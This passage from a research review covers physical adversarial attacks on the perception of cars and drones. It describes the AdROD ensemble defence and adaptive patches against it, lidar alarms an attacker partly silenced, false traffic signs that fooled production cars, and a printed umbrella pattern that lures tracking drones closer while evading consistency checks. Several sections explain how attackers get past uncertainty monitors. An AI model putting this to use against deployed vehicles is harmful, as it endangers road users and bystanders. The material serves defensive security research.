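The same random numbers also determine how to scramble the image. The software cuts it into blocks of four by four pixels and rearranges the pixels in each block, using a different order for each colour channel. Each generated detector has learned to process images scrambled in its own way, so the fine pattern of a patch reaches the ten detectors in ten different arrangements.

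The table shows what each component contributed against SysAdv, a published stop-sign patch optimised for the sign sizes a moving car would encounter. The researchers pasted the patch digitally onto stop signs in COCO, a large collection of photographs. An attack counted as successful if no box overlapped the sign, the label was wrong or the box was badly placed. The mAP column gives accuracy on clean images.

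| Setup | Attack success rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Scrambling, no retraining | 83.4% | 13.2% |
| Ten detectors with different weights | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Scrambling, with training | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Different weights and scrambling, with training | 19.5% | 42.4% |

Neither component was enough alone. Using both reduced the attack's success rate to 19.5%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images. These ensembles kept every box that any of the ten detectors reported, so they also kept the false detections of all ten.

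### Disagreement as a reason to keep a box

The always-on version, AdROD-I, uses disagreement to separate hidden objects from false detections. For each candidate location it computes the variance of the objectness scores $o_k$ from the ten detectors:

$$U = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} (o_k - \bar o)^2$$

It then processes the frame as follows:

1. Rank all candidate locations by $U$, with the most disputed first.
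2. Keep every box with a confidence of at least 0.5.
3. Keep a box with a lower confidence only if its location is among the ten most disputed.
4. Drop anything below 0.3, remove overlapping boxes, and merge the rest with the original detector's results on the unscrambled image.

Suppose a patch lowers a stop sign's objectness score to 0.10 in seven of ten detectors, while the other three give it 0.45. The variance of the scores is 0.026. A bush that all ten mistake for a sign, with scores between 0.40 and 0.45, has a variance of at most 0.0006. The sign and the bush have the same highest score, 0.45, so a confidence threshold can't separate them, but the variance can. AdROD-I keeps a doubtful box because its uncertainty is high, which is the reason an ordinary uncertainty monitor would reject it.

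With this rule, accuracy on clean images recovered to 54.1% and the attack success rate stayed at 19.5%. The rule therefore removed false detections, while the ensemble had already resisted the patch when it kept every box.

AdROD-II, a version that needs less computation, normally runs only the original detector and tracks each object from frame to frame. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the software generates new detectors one at a time until one finds it again. This version relies on the lost track instead of an uncertainty estimate. It can't help if the patch hides the sign the whole time it is in view, because the software never starts tracking the sign.

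### Ordinary patches, pasted and printed

AdROD-I also reduced the success of patches on other objects. The success rates of two patches on people fell from 59% and 69% to 9% and 17%. Cars were harder to protect, with success rates falling from 91% and 87% to 25% and 29%. A smoother version of SysAdv was weaker initially but lost less of its effect, falling from 37.5% to 15.3%. This is expected, because scrambling neighbouring pixels changes a smooth pattern less than a detailed one.

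For an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues printed the ordinary SysAdv patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a car with a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect until the car was within 12 metres. It then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres. Its average success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

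The defence performed worse on recordings from a security challenge, in which a third party drove the vehicle at 20 km/h. The camera's wide field of view made the sign look smaller, so Wu and colleagues prepared patches at two resolutions.

| Printed patch | Undefended | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| High resolution | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

These percentages match counts out of 32 and 29 frames, or about three seconds of video per patch at ten frames per second. If those were the totals, the two versions of AdROD differed by one frame on the high-resolution patch. The defence processed the recordings afterwards and did not control the vehicle.

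### Knowing the components

None of the patches so far was designed with AdROD in mind. Wu and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the whole procedure except the random numbers drawn while the car is driving. This attacker generates surrogate detectors and optimises one patch to hide the sign, on average, from the surrogates and the original detector. The tests varied the attacker's knowledge and the number of surrogates.

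| What the attacker has besides the original detector | Surrogates | Success, undefended | Success, AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Detectors generated in the past | 2 | 62.5% | 24.1% |
| Detectors generated in the past | 10 | 32.6% | 18.4% |
| The HyperNetwork | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| The HyperNetwork | 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| Both | 2 | 62.8% | 24.5% |
| Both | 10 | 23.4% | 16.9% |

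The best adaptive patch raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.7%, an increase of about 16 signs out of roughly 256. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence remains robust against an attacker who knows its components.

The rows with ten surrogates cast doubt on the attack. Those patches hid only 22 to 33% of signs from the undefended detector, although the attacker had full access to it and was optimising against it. Wu and colleagues explain that a patch has to fool more detectors as the number of surrogates grows. The averaging may also have contributed. If all detectors had equal weight, the undefended one made up a third of the loss with two surrogates and only an eleventh with ten. But the weighting can't explain why success against AdROD also fell, from 25.7% to 15.3% for an attacker with the HyperNetwork, even though the generated detectors made up more of the loss.

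Adding surrogates normally helps an attacker. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, optimised images on up to 64 image classifiers and found that success on unseen classifiers rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates. They also found that a common momentum-based attack suffered from what they call gradient conflict, where the gradients of many models pointed in such different directions that their average shrank towards zero and the search stalled. Methods that favour directions the models share avoided this problem. Adjusting the weight of each detector during the search, as Zhu, Zhou and colleagues did with two detectors, might also help.

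Gradient conflict could explain why AdROD's ten-surrogate patches are weak, though the experiments differ in important ways. Liu, Chen and colleagues made small changes to whole images, and all their classifiers received the same image. AdROD's detectors each receive a differently scrambled image, so they may share fewer weaknesses. If so, even a good optimiser would have difficulty finding an effective patch.

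Another result in the table also suggests that the search was weak. An attacker with both the HyperNetwork and past detectors can always ignore the past detectors, so the best attack with both must succeed at least as often as the best attack with the HyperNetwork alone. But the measured success rate was 24.5% with both and 25.7% with the HyperNetwork alone. The gap is only about three signs and could be chance, but the true worst-case rate may well be higher than either figure.

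### Penalising disagreement

The joint attack added the disagreement between $S$ surrogates to the hiding loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hide}} + \alpha_{\text{dis}} \cdot \operatorname{Var}(o_1, \dots, o_S)$$

Here $o_i$ is the objectness that surrogate $i$ gives the stop sign. A lower variance should move the sign down AdROD-I's ranking, so that the software discards its box as a probable false detection. Wu and colleagues used the HyperNetwork with two surrogates, the strongest setting from the previous test, and tried six weights $\alpha_{\text{dis}}$ from 0.1 to 100. At every weight, the patch's success rate against AdROD was below the 25.7% it had reached without the penalty. Large weights also made the patch worse at hiding the sign from the undefended detector.

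They attribute this to a conflict between hiding the sign and making the detectors respond alike. Byrd Victorica and colleagues had seen a similar effect with their patch alarm, where patches became less effective at hiding objects faster than they became harder to detect.

For objectness, however, the aims conflict only during the search. If all ten detectors give the sign an objectness below 0.1, it is well hidden and the variance can't exceed 0.0025. As with classifiers, the variance peaks partway through the search, when the patch has fooled only some of the detectors. It is 0.16 if five detectors give 0.9 and five give 0.1.

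A fixed penalty makes this middle region hard to cross. Suppose the hiding loss is the average objectness of two surrogates, one still at 0.9 and the other already down to 0.1. A small rise in the lower score increases the hiding loss at a rate of 0.5 but reduces the variance at a rate of 0.4. If $\alpha_{\text{dis}}$ is above 1.25, the optimisation will therefore push the fooled detector towards recognising the sign again. The actual loss has other terms and weights, so 1.25 is not the exact limit in the experiment, but the same effect occurs there.

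Bryniarski and colleagues and Feng and colleagues had avoided this difficulty with classifiers by working on one aim at a time. Ledda and colleagues found that pushing every prediction towards the same class was more effective than minimising the variance. The equivalent attack here would be to hide the object from every surrogate.

AdROD-I's rule also left little room for the penalty to help the attacker. It keeps every box with a confidence of 0.5 or more and discards every box below 0.3, whether or not the detectors agree. Disagreement matters only for a sign whose highest-confidence box falls between those values. Wu and colleagues don't give the number of signs in that range, but they report that attack success depended less on how many disputed boxes the software kept than on how many detectors it ran. Most of the protection seems to come from the chance that at least one of ten detectors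 still finds the sign. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an attacker would fare against a monitor that depends on disagreement alone.

A more decisive test would start with an optimiser that can hide the sign from most of its surrogates, including the undefended detector, when it has ten or more. The optimiser would then lower the disagreement using steps that don't undo the hiding. Enlarging the patch until the attack succeeds would show whether the search works at all. If a patch made this way still failed on newly generated detectors at a realistic size, that would be much better evidence that random weights and scrambling prevent transfer. The test should also take place outdoors, since Wu and colleagues report road tests only with ordinary patches and do not mention printing an adaptive one.

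### Frame rate and braking

Running ten extra detectors makes AdROD-I slow. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, it processes 5.4 frames per second, compared with 66.9 for the undefended detector. At 5.4 frames per second, a car moving at 40 km/h travels about two metres between frames. AdROD-II runs at nearly the undefended speed when there is no attack and averages 13.9 frames per second during one, which meets the 100-millisecond deadline that Wu and colleagues take from earlier work on self-driving cars.

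The braking tests used a simulated car that starts to brake once it has detected a stop sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them consecutive. Without a patch, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with or without the defence. With the ordinary SysAdv patch, the undefended car got rapidly worse at stopping as its speed increased. At 40 km/h it missed more than half of its stops, even when the patch was slightly weaker than the standard one. Neither version of AdROD missed a stop at up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h AdROD-I missed none, while AdROD-II had a rare miss because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track.

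Those runs processed 20 frames per second, about four times what AdROD-I managed on the Jetson, so Wu and colleagues repeated them at lower rates. AdROD-I missed no stops even at five frames per second and 40 km/h, but AdROD-II missed more stops at five to ten frames per second. The low frame rate therefore did not cancel the benefit in this scenario, which involved one kind of sign and a patch designed without regard to the defence. A patch adapted to the defence could give different results, especially if it succeeded in consecutive frames captured close to the sign.

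### A lidar alarm that an attacker partly silenced

A team with some of the same members had tested a similar defence on lidar a year earlier. A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. In *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a HyperNetwork to generate four vehicle detectors. To save computing time, one version of their system runs these detectors only after an alarm.

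The alarm itself measures disagreement. Two randomly generated layers process the same internal features of the original detector, and the software compares their outputs:

$$I = 1 - \cos\big(\delta_1(f), \delta_2(f)\big)$$

Here $f$ stands for the features and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the two layers. Xu and colleagues trained the layers to give similar outputs on clean scenes and different outputs on attacked scenes. If $I$ stays below a threshold, the car uses only the original detector.

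The researchers tested three attacks on 154 recorded scenes. Two hide a car, one by placing three pieces of cardboard near it and the other by injecting false laser points. The third uses injected points to create a car that isn't there. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, depending on which parts of the system the attacker optimised against.

| Optimised against | Cardboard hides car | Laser hides car | Laser creates car |
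|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, no defence in use | 64.9% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
| Original detector | 5.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Original and generated detectors | 11.7% | 5.2% | 24.3% |
| Original detector and alarm | 3.0% | 21.4% | 5.8% |
| All three | 5.2% | 10.4% | 26.2% |

Attacking the detector and the alarm together clearly helped in laser hiding. Attackers who ignored the alarm hid the car in at most 5.2% of scenes (8 scenes), while those who also targeted it hid the car in 21.4% (33 scenes). This gain was possible because the generated detectors run only when the alarm goes off. If it doesn't, the attacker has to fool only the original detector, whose parameters are known. AdROD-I, by contrast, runs all its detectors on every frame.

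The cardboard attack gained nothing from targeting the alarm. It searches for good positions by trial and error, while the laser attack has far more freedom to satisfy two conditions because it follows gradients and can place 200 points. Laser hiding became less successful when the attacker targeted the generated detectors as well as the alarm, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising against two sources of randomness. They count 21.4% as the result for their defence because an attacker who knew everything could still choose the simpler attack.

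Using fresh detectors seemed to make the system more robust here. Laser hiding succeeded in 45.4% of scenes against a fixed ensemble of four detectors, all known to the attacker, compared with 6.7% when the system generated new detectors and ran them all the time. By contrast, most of the noise-based defences that Lucas and colleagues froze stayed about as robust. The comparison between fixed and generated detectors is imperfect, however, because the fixed ones were trained from scratch and the generated ones share layers with the original detector.

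Xu and colleagues also used cardboard to hide a real car from a lidar outdoors. The alarm sounded at all 11 sensor positions where the attack worked, and the generated detectors found the car again at 8 of them. On recordings from a third party's vehicle, the attack worked at 6 of 17 positions, and the defence recovered the car at all 6. These outdoor tests did not include laser hiding, the only attack for which targeting the alarm made a large difference.

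### False objects on which every model should agree

Disagreement is a poor defence if the false data look like a real object. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could replay a recorded point cloud of a real car into the lidar might defeat their system, because the attack does not depend on any particular network. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) extends the idea to vehicles that combine lidar with a camera. The attacker injects lidar points at a chosen location and projects a light pattern so that the camera shows a matching object there. The paper argues that the combined features are then indistinguishable from those of a real object and that the network will report it with high confidence. If so, nothing would make the members of an ensemble disagree, and the attacker would not need an uncertainty term in the loss.

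Comparing the sensors with each other may not reveal hidden objects either. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports that a single three-dimensional object can degrade detectors that use one camera as well as those that combine a camera with lidar. The attack targets detection, so the paper doesn't show how an uncertainty estimate would respond.

There is less evidence for networks that estimate distance from a single camera image. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) reports that a depth network's uncertainty rose steadily under the fast gradient sign method and was highest in the parts of the image with the largest errors. That attack took a single step and did not try to lower the uncertainty, and the paper does not present the result as a defence. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected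 light onto real objects and adjusted the pattern based on what the camera recorded, until parts of the objects vanished from the depth map. Their attack also targets the depth estimate. A joint attack would have to produce a wrong distance and low uncertainty at the same pixels.

Researchers still rarely test detectors against attackers who know about them, even in new work. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for attacks that disturb a driving system's camera signal with sound or electromagnetic waves, and it assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The paper argues that an attack adapted to evade the detector would need very precise wave patterns, which background noise would make hard to produce, but it leaves testing such an attack to later research.

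## 2019 to 2026: what has been shown on deployed cars and robots

Most of the attacks so far ran against research models that anyone can download. A production car is harder to attack because the manufacturer keeps the network's parameters secret, and tracking, planning and control software sits between the network and the brakes. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), even attacks that make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time can fail to affect the complete driving system.

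Researchers have fooled commercial cars and drones with printed patterns. They could see only what each machine displayed, transmitted or did, so they could not read any internal uncertainty estimates. Their results therefore measure how often an attack gets past all the manufacturer's built-in safeguards, which may or may not include an uncertainty monitor.

### Altered speed limits on a test track

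Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe what they believe was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. They altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They had no access to the car's network, so they computed the changes on their own classifiers, trained on German signs. They used Carlini and Wagner's loss, averaged over random changes of perspective, brightness and size, and kept the alterations grey so that the marks could pass for wear or sun damage.

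The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work on the car. To avoid printing hundreds of them, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from different angles at distances of 7 to 15 metres, and ran the photographs through another classifier. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers chose a final set from these by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove a car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert.

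About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had all passed the screening, so a randomly chosen adversarial sign would be much less likely to work. But an attacker can do the screening without access to the car and needs only one working sign.

In response to the signs, the car read the original limit, read the attacker's limit, displayed nothing, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure when the car displayed nothing and as a success when it stopped recognising signs. A car whose uncertainty monitor rejected a doubtful reading would also display nothing, so a monitor could have caused some of those failures. The temporary loss of sign recognition could have been a software fault or a deliberate fallback, and they had no way to find out which.

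The attack by Morgulis and colleagues favoured confident errors on the substitute classifier. It typically required the wrong label's raw score to exceed the next highest by 5 to 50. With two classes, a lead of 5 corresponds to a softmax confidence of 99.3%. Where the search reached the required margin, a confidence check on the substitute would have accepted the wrong label, but the car's own network may have given that label much lower confidence.

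### Thirty combinations on four car models

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, because testing one car can't show whether such attacks work in general. They name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they used. Two models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that did both, so there were five functions to attack.

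The researchers chose three published hiding attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. Since none had public code, they rebuilt all three with advice from the attacks' original developers. They computed each patch on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The three attacks, two substitutes and five functions gave 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past each patched sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign.

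| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful runs on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the patch had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car model. One used an RP₂ patch computed on Faster R-CNN and the other a SIB patch computed on YOLOv5. No attack worked against that model's speed-limit recognition. FTE, the attack with the best published record, had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car but failed on all four models tested.

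The vulnerable model's stop-sign recognition failed every time against two different patches, so the low average understates the risk to its owners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or used an older design, but they couldn't inspect it to check.

Three runs per combination also leave a lot of uncertainty about each failure. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues reply that the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach, so a few more runs would probably not have changed the results. They also estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is on the high side because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, including one they didn't test.

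### Sign memory

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four car models stored a sign once they had detected it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past its former location. These three models behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of its last detection, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

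With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose there are $m$ separate chances, and the attack succeeds at chance $j$ with probability $f_j$. If the chances are independent, then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

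Wang and colleagues calculate the number of chances as $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a detection.

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, a patch that hides the sign with probability 0.9 at each chance keeps it hidden throughout only 35% of the time. A false sign that fools the car with probability 0.1 at each chance succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues use two to five chances in their own example. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, the patch keeps the sign hidden throughout 3% of the time, and the false sign fools the car at least once 97% of the time.

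An attack's chances during a real approach are correlated, because the patch, the light and the network stay the same. If one result fully determined the rest, ten chances would count as one, and the two attacks in the illustration would succeed 90% and 10% of the time. The success rate for a given car lies somewhere between the rates for fully dependent and fully independent chances.

The formula gives considerably lower success rates than those published for older attacks on research detectors. The table compares the average share of frames in which a printed patch hid a stop sign with the calculated chance of hiding it during a whole approach at 25 to 35 mph. The attacker had full access to the detector.

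| Attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid the sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car with sign memory would probably detect and store the sign in time. For transfer attacks, the average success rate fell from 39.1% when measured by frame to 12.6% when measured by approach. Much of the gap between the original papers' results and those on commercial cars may therefore exist because the papers counted frames, while the car tests counted whole approaches.

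Sign memory can't explain all of these results. One of the four models had no sign memory when tested with a stop sign, yet all six attacks on it failed. Both successful combinations involved a model with sign memory.

The low speed of the tests also made hiding signs harder. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, so the car took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign. At 30 mph it would take about two seconds. If storing a sign takes one second, the car has 13 chances to store it at 5 mph and two at 30 mph. If a patch has a 90% chance of preventing this each time, independently, it would hide the sign for the whole approach 25% of the time at 5 mph and 81% of the time at 30 mph. Hiding attacks may therefore work better in traffic than they did on the rooftop car park where the tests took place.

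Sign memory also affects how much an uncertainty monitor can help. Suppose a false sign fools the detector every time and the monitor rejects 90% of the false detections. Over ten independent detections, at least one gets past the monitor 65% of the time, and the car stores the sign. When a patch hides a real sign, the monitor may even help the attacker, because an ordinary monitor discards uncertain detections, even though a single one would be enough for the car to store the sign.

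### False signs on the dashboard

The formula suggests that false signs should be the easier attack on a commercial car, and a later test supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector identifies as traffic signs. One example has a painted ghost where a stop sign's text would be.

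The search adjusts the generator's inputs with two losses. One keeps the picture close to a written description that leaves out the real sign's features. The other pushes up the score of the false sign:

$$L_d = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \max(0,\; s_{\min} - s_c)^2$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidate boxes that best overlap the picture, $s_c$ is candidate $c$'s score for the false sign, and $s_{\min}$ is the detector's confidence threshold. This loss falls to zero once all these scores reach the threshold, so minimizing it does not require the detector to be any more confident than that.

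Ma and colleagues drove two production cars from leading brands past the printed pictures on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or to the side. The pictures were meant to make the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a "children crossing" sign. A person in the back seat watched the displays. Over ten runs in each scenario, the cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time. After each run, the researchers drove away and made sure that the car had cleared its memory, so that a success in one run could not carry over into the next.

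This result is compatible with the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured. Their patches had to keep a real sign off the display throughout the car's approach, whereas DiffSign's pictures had to produce only one stored detection. DiffSign also used a newer attack method and was tested on only two cars. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other models or signs.

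Ma and colleagues' tests on research detectors also bear on ensembles. They computed the false stop sign using YOLOv5, filmed the printed picture outdoors and ran seven detectors of different designs on the recordings. In the last ten metres, each detector found a stop sign in at least 96% of frames. An ensemble of them would have agreed on the wrong label almost all the time, although the attack was not designed to reduce disagreement. The detectors agreed less at 25 to 30 metres, where YOLOv4 detected the false sign in only 17% of frames and YOLOv11 in 62%, while the other five detected it in 81 to 100%. A monitor based on disagreement would therefore have been most likely to catch the attack early in the approach. Ma and colleagues did not compute an uncertainty estimate from the seven outputs.

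Defences against DiffSign were tested on YOLOv5 rather than on the cars. NutNet, one of the three best defences in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. With NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. Both defences look for patterns typical of adversarial patches, and a picture from an image generator has fewer of these patterns.

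DiffSign's pictures fooled people less often than they fooled detectors. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, and 41% thought the pictures could plausibly appear in daily life.

### What the displays leave open

Car makers don't publish how their uncertainty monitors work, or whether their sign recognition has one. A false sign on the dashboard is good evidence that the sign passed the car's existing checks, but the car might have no uncertainty estimate for signs, or might have computed a fairly high one that was still below the alarm threshold. A hidden sign is even less informative, because a monitor has no detection to score.

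A manufacturer might also reasonably accept less certain detections for a dashboard icon than for an emergency stop. DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs of a driving simulation, but the simulated car used research software, and the tests on real cars recorded only what appeared on the displays.

A manufacturer could settle much of this by replaying camera recordings of the printed signs through its own network and reading the scores. Outsiders would need access to those scores to do the same.

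### An umbrella that pulls drones closer

DJI, a large drone maker, describes a simple uncertainty monitor in its developer documentation for a function that follows a moving subject. If the tracking algorithm's confidence in its target falls too low, the aircraft stops flying relative to that target. A separate low-confidence state warns that the aircraft may soon prompt the user to confirm the target or may lose it altogether.

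*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a printed umbrella to attack drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each frame and moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer. The pattern on the umbrella makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches the attacker.

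The final distance follows from simple geometry. Let $d_0$ be the starting distance, $\lambda$ the length of the umbrella divided by that of the person, and $r$ the length of the false box divided by that of the umbrella. The drone flies forward until the false box looks as large as the person did at the start, which happens at

$$d = \lambda \, r \, d_0$$

If the umbrella is 0.6 times as long as the person and the false box covers half of it, a drone that starts at 12 metres stops at 3.6 metres. To pull the drone closer, the false box has to cover a shrinking part of the umbrella as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues designed some patterns to do this by simulating the approach while searching for the patterns.

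Their objective has a term for the size and position of the false box and another for the tracker's confidence:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(\text{score}_i)$$

where the average runs over the tracker's candidates in all the simulated frames. They added this term because a drone's control software acts on a tracking result only when the confidence is high enough, and they cite DJI's documentation for this. The attack therefore pursues a wrong box and a high confidence together, which is the form of a joint attack against a monitor based on a single network's confidence.

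The researchers computed the patterns using research trackers, then flew three commercial drones ten times each. A net gun has a range of nine metres, a known attack that shines light into a drone's cameras has a range of six metres, and at half a metre the drone is close enough to hit with the umbrella.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
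| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

A recording of the DJI Mini 4 Pro's remote control shows the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella, so the false box did cause the drone to approach. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracking state. This is hard to judge because the Mini 4 Pro started ten metres further away.

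Only one umbrella design worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues had computed it on MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, without simulating the approach, and the pattern contained a shape like a standing person. That shape may explain why the design transferred, since any tracker that follows people is likely to follow a small picture of one. If so, disagreement among trackers would be a weak warning of the attack, because several could all follow the small figure with high confidence.

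Xie and colleagues also designed umbrellas to evade consistency checks, which compare the tracker's output with other evidence. One check, PercepGuard, measures how the box changes over ten frames and raises an alarm if the changes don't match a pedestrian's. It flagged 60.7% of attacks not designed to evade it, but only 2.8% of those that kept the false box in human proportions. VOGUES also compares the output with a separate detector and a body-pose estimate. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% when the attacks were designed to evade it. It also raised an alarm for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, so it was barely usable at that setting.

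Evading the checks weakened the attack only slightly, and in some cases the constrained patterns shrank the box more often than the unconstrained ones. In AdROD, by contrast, the penalty on disagreement weakened the patch. Xie and colleagues tested evasion on recorded video, using research trackers whose parameters they knew. They did not test the evasive umbrellas against the commercial drones.

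The strongest results came from the same research trackers. The attack brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial on two trackers when the patterns simulated the approach, and never did without the simulation. For safety, a person carried the drone forward until the box had regained its original size. These trials confirm that the false box keeps shrinking at close range, but they did not include anything a flying drone's control software might do to stop.

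### Driving policies, lane keeping and combined sensors

Some robots learn to steer directly from camera images, without a separate list of detected objects. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, an attack on this kind of driving policy. The attacker's car carries a screen that shows adversarial patches to the car behind it, to try to lead that car along a route the attacker chooses. The victim in the physical test was a Donkey Car, a small hobby vehicle with a camera, controlled by a driving network on a server. Success on this research platform would not show that a commercial vehicle would follow the same patches.

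*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) adds an uncertainty estimate to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane. The modified system estimates how uncertain the perceived lane is and uses that estimate in planning and control. The test used recorded images of a straight highway at 20 metres per second and a simple model of the car's motion. With the original software, an attack on the lane images pushed the car more than 1.5 metres off course, and the modified version reduced this deviation by about 66.8%. The result supports adjusting planning and control gradually with uncertainty instead of using it as an on-off alarm, but testing the uncertainty estimate itself would require an attack that moves the perceived lane while keeping the uncertainty low.

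Some attacks on sensors other than cameras bypass the perception network. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), describes ultrasonic jamming that stops parking sensors from detecting a parked vehicle. The jamming drowns out the returning echoes, so an uncertainty estimate on the camera image is irrelevant to this attack. Other attacks target the network. One placed false lidar points that made a detector report a vehicle about five metres ahead, and it succeeded 75% of the time. Another used specially shaped objects that a lidar detector missed 71% of the time when the attacker knew the detector's parameters, but much less often when the attacker did not.

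The survey lists each attack under a single sensor. If a car compares its camera with its lidar, an attacker has to fool both consistently. *Cross-Modal Phantom* and *Agent-OBJ* attempt this, but neither shows how such an attack would affect a production vehicle's uncertainty estimate.

### How close the tests come to a joint attack

The commercial tests differ in how far they went towards controlling an uncertainty estimate.

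| Test | Commercial machines | Uncertainty monitor running | Attack aimed at an uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | One car | Unknown | Indirectly, through a required lead for the wrong label on a substitute |
| Wang and colleagues | Four car models | Unknown | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Two cars | Unknown | Only up to the detection threshold of a substitute |
| Xie and colleagues | Three drones | Possibly, since DJI documents a confidence check for its tracking function | Yes, the confidence of a substitute tracker |

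None of these tests demonstrates a complete joint attack on a deployed machine. *FlyTrap* comes closest because it deliberately raised tracking confidence and then moved commercial drones, but it doesn't include a reading of the drone's own confidence during the attack. DJI's documentation describes separate high-confidence and low-confidence tracking states, so a researcher could record the state while the umbrella is open if the drone reports it. If confidence stayed high as the drone approached, that would be direct evidence of a joint attack against this simple kind of monitor. Showing the same for Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble would require a commercial machine known to use one.

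A complete joint attack may exist outside these studies, since both attackers and manufacturers would have reasons not to disclose one. The tests also cover only sign recognition and the tracking of people, so their success rates are weak evidence of how attacks would perform on delivery robots or robot arms. AdROD's road tests used a research detector, so they are not in this table either.

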